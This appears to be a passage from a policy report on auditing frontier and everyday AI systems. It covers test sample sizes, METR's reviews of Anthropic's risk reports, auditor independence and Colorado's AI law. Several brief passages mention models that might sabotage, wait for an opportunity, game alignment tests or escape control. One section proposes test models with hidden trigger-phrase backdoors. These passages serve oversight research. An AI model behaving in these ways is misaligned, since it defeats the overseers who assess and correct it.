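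Even a well-designed test can give a result too close to a threshold to show whether it has been crossed. The risks covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include AI automating AI research and speeding it up dangerously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report on this risk. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

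METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.27. A cautious rule would base the duty on the top of that range, so that a developer couldn't avoid it because the evidence was uncertain. This would cause more false alarms and give developers a reason to measure more precisely.

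Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's report lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but they mean that readers can't tell whether the risk has grown just by comparing the verdicts in the two reports.

### How many clean trials are enough?

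A test in which nothing goes wrong shows only that testers found no problem, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they tested.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If each conversation is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is 0.999^*n*. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean conversations that such a chatbot would pass less than 5% of the time:

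0.999^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

They therefore need 2,995 conversations without a single failure. A handy approximation is to divide three by the failure rate, which gives 3,000.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence | Chance that a chatbot failing once in 1,000 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
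| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million trials without a failure. That may be affordable for short conversations that a computer can grade, but not for agents that work for hours on each task. At $50 a run, even 3,000 runs would cost $150,000.

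A failure rate of one in 1,000 can also be far too high. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking, and after 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting it.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose 2% of conversations go on for hours, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those but never in shorter ones. Its overall failure rate would then be one in 1,000, but testers who use only short conversations could run three million and find no failures. The families suing OpenAI might reasonably care more about how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations than about its average failure rate.

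Sampling error also affects pass marks. A model that answers acceptably 89% of the time, just under China's pass mark of 90%, has about a 17% chance of passing on 1,000 random questions. If its developer could repeat the test with fresh questions, the model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator would need to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

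Public use provides a much larger sample than any laboratory test. METR (2026) relied partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was low. This evidence is useful, but it comes after release and includes only the failures somebody notices. It also does little to rule out a model waiting for a better opportunity for sabotage.

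### Findings that expire

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. It then stops being useful as a warning because it can't show how much further their abilities go. Mythos 5 did well enough on METR's 38 tasks that METR couldn't use them to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and information from Anthropic. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

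Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, and the company kept its "low" risk rating with noticeably less conviction. If an official had written METR's 38 tasks into a regulation in June, the test would already have been too easy for the newest model. Regulators could instead require a test on which even the best model still has room to improve, and replace it when models catch up, but someone would have to keep producing harder tasks.

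Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date. The same blog post describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result. If auditors checked the filters only on the days they visited, a gap that long could fall between two of the annual audits that Illinois will require.

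*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes. It proposes stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically when they no longer do. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing features continuously. In the hospital example, an audit might be valid only until the developer gives the model new hacking tools or removes a filter.

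More evidence can also make a risk look smaller. In May, METR (2026) reported that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research based only on the evidence in the company's report. Later evidence persuaded it to agree. A company can therefore reach a defensible conclusion before it has given outsiders good enough reasons to believe it.

### What each kind of access can establish

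Better tests solve only part of the problem, because an assessor may not be allowed to run them, as Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company trained and deployed a model, including documents, code and internal test results. Access to staff should have its own row in the table, because people can explain what the documents leave out.

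| Access | What an assessor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the model can do something, and how often it fails on the inputs tried | Abilities and failures that other inputs would bring out |
| Weights and activations | How well safeguards survive stronger attacks, and what the model can do after some retraining | Usually, why it behaves as it does, and whether the company uses the safeguards it describes |
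| Documents | What the company recorded about its data, tests, incidents and decisions | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How people interpreted the rules and used the results | Whether they remember accurately and speak freely |

An assessor with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past a safeguard, instead of guessing. The assessor can also retrain a copy of the model to stop it refusing requests. If the copy then gives competent instructions for an attack, the original's refusals had hidden an ability that anyone who stole the weights could use.

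The dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI was about the wording of a safety framework, so access to the model's weights wouldn't have resolved it.

Documents alone may not tell an auditor enough. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers in a fast-moving industry often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, so some records an auditor wants may never have been created. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing, and that auditors primarily need access to people. This is an exaggeration, since an auditor can search a million documents for a particular incident, but staff can say which ones matter.

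### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't tell how much to trust an audit unless they know what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe how much confidence an audit can provide, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could still produce a damning report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine particular systems. The paper recommends that frontier developers in general begin with AAL-1, and that those closest to the state of the art aim to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

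Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. No audit today can do that, so a law that relies on auditors to catch a determined liar requires more than they can yet deliver.

METR tried out a company-wide assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR staff also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that paper's support for deeper access isn't independent of METR, which has been getting such access.

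### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report gives the closest look yet at how far an outside assessment can get. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was low because its models probably didn't have strong hidden abilities and the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It also argued that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely to be present across most situations, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from misalignment that appeared only in some situations.

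Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's argument rather than running a new investigation. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

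That is much weaker support than the shared word "low" suggests. A model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe is fairly safe even if it has bad aims, but this reason for confidence gets weaker as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring capabilities well. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in the August report, and two months earlier METR had failed to find the model's upper limit with its software tasks.

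Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that had been left out of the public report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR got much more access for its work on automated research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. The three assessments METR published between June and November show what changed with access:

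| METR's assessment | Main evidence | Conclusion | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 38 software tasks run through an interface, past trends, a little information from Anthropic | Probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks | The upper limit of the model's capabilities |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report | Risk was probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Whether the models were misaligned |
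| Automated research, November | The private report and extensive non-public data | Catastrophic risk was low | Whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold |

Even in November, the evidence was hard to interpret. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. So employee-like access can give outsiders at most the knowledge the company already has.

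The public saw less of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But other researchers can't check whether they would interpret the evidence differently, which matters a great deal because two well-informed groups were unsure about it.

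### A prototype for more ordinary systems

An assessor often has an easier job outside the frontier companies, because the system has a defined purpose and produces countable results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype that combines such results with an examination of how an organisation developed and uses its system.

The assessor begins with a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor then uses a set of interview questions to find out whether developers, managers, users and others met their responsibilities. Finally, the assessor rates the work and its results against a table of good practices and writes a report with recommendations.

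An audit of the hotel chain's hiring tool might find an impact ratio above 0.80 and go no further. Interviews might reveal that the software company trained the tool to predict which applicants managers would interview, that recruiters thought it predicted job performance, and that nobody had monitored it since launch. The ratio would not necessarily reflect any of these problems.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems, one that tags business documents for further processing at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility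 and that the timing of an assessment matters.

These are promising results from a small trial. The researchers applied their own method in both pilots, so it is unclear whether an ordinary auditor would find the same problems or whether two auditors would agree. The six experts could judge only how useful the process looked from outside. Kim and colleagues don't try to show that better procedures cause better outcomes, and they call for larger studies over longer periods. A government could use the prototype now to help an agency review its housing tool, but there is too little evidence to base a legal penalty on its ratings.

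### What a law can safely ask of a test

Tests are best at showing that a system can do something, or that it has a particular error rate on a known group of people. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, that proves it can, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt might work. A law therefore has stronger evidence behind it when it imposes a duty after a bad result than when it removes one after a good result.

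By this standard, some duties in the frontier laws are realistic. An Illinois auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, though this doesn't show that the tests were adequate. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk requires more than tests can measure, so the result would depend mostly on the assessors' judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. Companies could make their claims easier to check, but they don't state them in a standard form that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

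A developer could start with narrower claims than a promise of "appropriate testing". It could say, for example, that its model breaks into fewer than five of 40 networks when given a stated set of tools and ten attempts at each. An auditor could repeat that test, and if the developer published the conditions, critics could argue that they are unrealistic. Such tests would still not support claims about a model's aims, so regulators would also have to rely on security measures that work even if the model is misaligned.

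Assessors disagree about how much they can learn from ordinary use. Chiodo wants them to sample what models do outside formal tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI laboratory Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling would help most with frequent failures, such as bad medical advice. Assessors would still need to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a secure setting to test for rare catastrophes.

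Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. On that view, an audit team with excellent test designers but no security engineer could establish what a model can do, but not whether the company can stop someone from stealing it.

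## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

In most audit schemes, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it the next year. This gives the auditor a reason to write a favorable report, even if its team has every kind of expert and full access to the AI developer.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer, and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a clean report but only a 50% chance after a damning one. A damning report therefore costs the auditor $120,000 in expected profit next year alone. Many audit rules would forbid the developer from offering a $120,000 bonus for a clean report, but the prospect of keeping the contract gives the auditor the same incentive.

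An auditor can keep its client happy without lying, by accepting the company's own definition of a vague legal term or testing a little less than it could have.

### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on whether it matters that companies pay their own auditors comes from polluting factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

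Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the rules included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

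The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the old system and put 233, chosen at random, into a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
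- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of the plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% of readings just below it, but the colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Such false reports were about 80% less common in the new system.

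Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations in the new one. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants strongly influenced this figure, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

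The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. With a flat fee but no random assignment, for example, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. They estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

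### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditing too. Gujarat already certified its auditors, rotated them and threatened to disqualify them. Proposals for AI auditors include the same measures, but in Gujarat they weren't enough to keep auditors independent while the plants hired them.

Repeat measurements work for AI audits only where there is an agreed measure. Two laboratories that sample the same wastewater with the same equipment should get similar results, and a second auditor could recompute the hotel chain's impact ratio of 0.70 from the same 1,000 applications. But METR and Anthropic were both very unsure how to interpret the same evidence on automated AI research. If a regulator paid frontier auditors for agreeing with a second assessor, the auditors might learn to predict that assessor's opinions instead of looking harder for risks.

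Random assignment is also harder with a handful of frontier developers than with 473 factories. An assessor needs months to understand a developer's systems and may learn secrets worth billions of dollars, so the developer has a legitimate interest in who is chosen. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like this. A regulator could, for instance, appoint an auditor for a non-renewable five-year term, which would remove the hope of being rehired.

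### Two failures outside AI

The auditors in Gujarat often skipped the measurements, but a client can also deceive an auditor who does inspect. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. It paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to act as its notified body, a role that also exists under the EU AI Act. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and paperwork on visits announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to make surprise visits or test the implants, unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. An auditor that competes for clients has little reason to make more checks than the rules require.

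In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In early 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, following complaints from Enron, Andersen took off the account a specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron collapsed that December. A ban on fees that depend on an audit's result wouldn't have solved this problem, because even without such a fee, Andersen's partners had plenty to lose if Enron left.

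### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a more recent test and closer to AI. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission yearly audits. These cover content moderation, advertising, recommendation algorithms and how the platform manages "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to commission these audits too.

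*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the independence rules. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Many of these firms already had business with the platforms. EY, for instance, audits the accounts of Apple, Alphabet and Meta.

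The first reports came out in late 2024. Zornetta's count of the verdicts on individual obligations shows how much they varied:

| Service and auditor | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
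| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| X (FTI Consulting) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deloitte's verdict on Booking.com shows that a large accounting firm can be hard on a paying client. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services for 2025, but this is weaker evidence of harshness because a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor checks 80 obligations and each has only a 2% chance of a negative finding, the overall opinion will be negative about 80% of the time.

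The share of negative findings on individual obligations fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, sees this as steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but the auditors may also have become more lenient, and nobody repeated a sample of the tests to check. KPMG's percentages also exclude the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion.

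### Where the auditors declined to judge

Those missing conclusions matter because many concern obligations that the Commission was investigating. The table shows that EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's 66 obligations because of these investigations. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended withholding verdicts in such cases. Albert thinks the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

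*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these obligations. After reading most of the first reports, Holznagel also concluded that auditors rarely tested the platforms thoroughly or decided for themselves what the law required. Under its contract with Meta, EY wouldn't give legal interpretations, so it used Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, the DSA requires timely decisions on users' complaints, and Meta defined "timely" as within 72 hours.

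In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the company's algorithms. If an audit of an AI system had the same exclusion, it would leave out most of what people want to know.

These reports can't show how much of the auditors' caution came from wanting to keep clients, because the DSA's duties on systemic risk are also vague and accountants may know too little about algorithms to judge them. X's experience more strongly suggests commercial pressure. FTI Consulting examined X's systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating them, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another accounting firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO declined to give conclusions where the Commission was investigating. KPMG found that BDO gave no negative verdicts on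 the obligations it did judge, compared with nine from FTI the year before.

FTI's fee hadn't depended on its findings, but it still lost X as a client. Other auditors might reasonably conclude that criticizing a client can lose them business, even if X also had other reasons for the change.

But commercial pressure doesn't silence every auditor. FTI was already known for being strict when it audited AliExpress, the only other service to change auditors between the first two rounds, in December 2025. Wikipedia kept its auditor, which went from giving it full marks to giving it the highest share of negative opinions of any service. FTI has also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

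A critical auditor can still be wrong. FTI concluded that X was giving outside researchers proper access to its public data, but the Commission disagreed and fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over that access.

### What the Commission has made of the reports

The European Commission's rules for these audits gave auditors a "special role" in assessing compliance early on, but the Commission has based its decisions on its own investigations. In 2024, for instance, KPMG reached no conclusion on how AliExpress managed systemic risks. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, so an early independent opinion would have been useful.

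By December 2025 the European Commission still hadn't formally said whether auditors may decline to judge matters under investigation. A year later it began evaluating the whole Digital Services Act, a review due to finish by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several provisions for review, but not audits.

The audits have still given the public new information, including Meta's 72-hour definition. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first round a step forward in accountability. Even Holznagel thinks the findings can help regulators push for better compliance. An audit by an only partly independent auditor can be useful if readers know what it left out.

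### The American designs

The American designs for auditing frontier AI leave the main conflict of interest in place, because developers can still choose their auditors. The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on a compliance auditor's findings, but a developer could still choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one, as X replaced FTI. Illinois also lets developers choose and replace their auditors. California's SB 813 would have the state designate assessors, which resembles the certification that Gujarat already had when 29% of readings were false.

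The federal bill comes closest to the Gujarat reforms in letting an official order a second assessment to check the work of a licensed assessor (IVO). In Gujarat, auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. If the official ordered second assessments only after a scandal, IVOs would have much less reason to worry about them. Repeat checks would be harder in Illinois without an explicit right to the full report.

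Congress or a state could go further, without assigning auditors at random, by requiring a developer that drops its auditor to say publicly whether they had disagreed. American public companies already have to do this when they change the firm that audits their accounts. X could still have replaced FTI under such a rule, but their dispute would have been public when BDO started work.

### Reputation, licences and lawsuits

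Defenders of client-paid audits reply that an auditor also has a reputation to protect, since a report from a firm known for leniency is worth little. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat.

But an auditor can also benefit from a reputation for leniency if the people who read its reports aren't the people who pay for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Andersen had a strong reputation to lose, and Enron brought in less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, so protecting Enron wasn't worth the risk to the firm, which the scandal destroyed. But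 the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm did.

Licensing is a better answer if someone inspects the auditors' work. After Enron, Congress set up a board that can investigate and fine the auditors of public companies. Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had testified in favour. Inspection can catch serious misconduct, but the penalty may come years after it began. In November 2025, according to Albert, the UK regulator fined BDO, a licensed firm, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unconnected with X.

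Lawsuits could make auditors more careful, but the DSA suggests they can also make auditors say less. A firm that fears being proved wrong may decline to give an opinion, particularly where the risk is serious and the evidence is disputed. The FRONTIER Act instead protects IVOs from most lawsuits. A compromise would be to protect assessors from liability for honest mistakes but not for negligence, such as reporting on tests they never ran.

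### A trial for AI auditors

New York's hiring audits would be a good place to repeat the Gujarat experiment, because the impact ratio is an agreed measure. The city could take a group of employers and let half of them choose their auditors as usual. It would assign auditors to the other half at random and pay those auditors a flat fee from a common fund. A second team would then recompute all the ratios from the original hiring records and count how many audits in each half had wrongly reported a ratio of 0.80 or more.

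If the reform cut false reports as sharply as in Gujarat, from 29% to about 5%, rechecking around 40 audits in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 in each group. Gerchick and colleagues found only 116 audits, often several from the same employer, so with that many the city might be able to detect only a large effect. With more audits, it could also test random assignment and repeat checks separately, which the Gujarat trial couldn't do.

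Frontier AI has too few developers for this design and no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so researchers would have to create cases where they know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A government testing institute could build mock developers for this purpose. Each would have a model with a hidden fault, such as giving dangerous instructions after a particular phrase, and company records that lack a promised safety test.

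The institute would then hire real audit firms to examine the mock developers. It would tell half the firms that the developer they audit will decide whether to give them a second, well-paid contract, and tell the other half that the institute will award those contracts by lottery. All the firms would get the same access, time and fee.

The institute should compare the firms' working notes with their final reports. If firms that depended on the developer found as many faults as the others but left more of them out of their reports, lawmakers would have a strong reason to stop developers from choosing their auditors. If both groups missed the same faults, changing who hires the auditor would do little good until auditors had better methods.

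## Do regulators keep their powers, staff and political support?

A law that stopped developers from choosing their own auditors would help only if it lasted until companies had to obey it. Colorado adopted its first general AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Two months later, the EU postponed the main duties in its AI Act, six days before most of them would have applied.

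### Colorado's first law

The 2024 act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, says developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In Colorado, the hypothetical hotel chain would have had to run a risk management programme, write an impact assessment and check each year whether its hiring tool was discriminating. If it found discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. HR Dive reported that the assessments were due every year and within 90 days of any modification.

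The legislature delayed the start of these duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. According to the Miami Herald, both the tech industry and groups that wanted to regulate AI had criticised the act, and by April lawmakers were preparing their third attempt to rewrite it.

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The US Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, objecting that Colorado's act made companies prevent even unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

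The Justice Department argues that requiring companies to prevent disparities like the one in the hotel chain's results pushes them to adjust their systems with race or sex in mind, and that doing so is itself discrimination. That would be a fair description of adding points to women's scores. But if the tool was lowering applicants' scores for gaps in their work history, and those gaps didn't predict who would be a good receptionist, the chain could stop counting them for everyone.

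No court has ruled on this argument. On the day the Justice Department joined, all sides, including the attorney general, asked the court to suspend the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that they said legislators might replace or amend the act. The governor signed a replacement act on 14 May.

### What the replacement kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It changes the main duties as follows:

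| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact | Yes | Dropped |
| Check every year for discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Publish a summary of the systems offered or used | Yes | Dropped |
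| Give deployers information about the system | Yes | Kept, without the material for impact assessments |
| Tell people that a system will influence a decision | Yes | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
| Offer human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

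The legislature dropped companies' duty to study how their systems treated groups of people, and mostly kept the duties that help individuals deal with decisions about them. Suppose all 1,000 of the hotel chain's applicants were in Colorado. Within 30 days, each of the 736 people the tool rejected would get a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it. But the new act wouldn't require anyone to calculate the impact ratio of 0.70.

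A rejected applicant could ask for a person to reconsider her case, and the reviewer would have to look at the evidence rather than default to the tool's output. New York City's hiring law gives her no comparable right. A review could get her an interview if the tool had misread the dates of her last job. It wouldn't help her discover that the tool passed women at a lower rate than men, and the chain would have less reason to find out.

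PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revised law shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true of outcomes for individuals, but the 2024 act had stronger duties concerning outcomes across a group.

In other respects the new act is fairly broad. It covers any system whose output affects the result of a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. In New York, the hotel chain could avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than experience, but Colorado's act would almost certainly still cover the tool. The act also applies to small companies and nonprofits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts the act with California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day but exempt many smaller businesses and apply only where a system substantially replaces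 human decision-making.

The new act also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, according to what each did, in lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws. A developer can't use its contract to make the deployer cover damages for the developer's own part in the discrimination, provided the deployer used the tool as intended. Derek Mobley spent more than a year establishing that Workday, a software vendor, could be a defendant in his federal case.

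### Rules, staff and a frozen start

The attorney general has to write rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. His office published a first draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October.

Only the company knows how much weight its staff gave to a tool's score, so one draft rule presumes that the tool influenced a decision if the person making it saw the tool's output and the decision matched. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who reads every CV may simply agree with the tool. But the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the information independently, and an employer can keep that evidence much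 more easily than a rejected applicant can find it.

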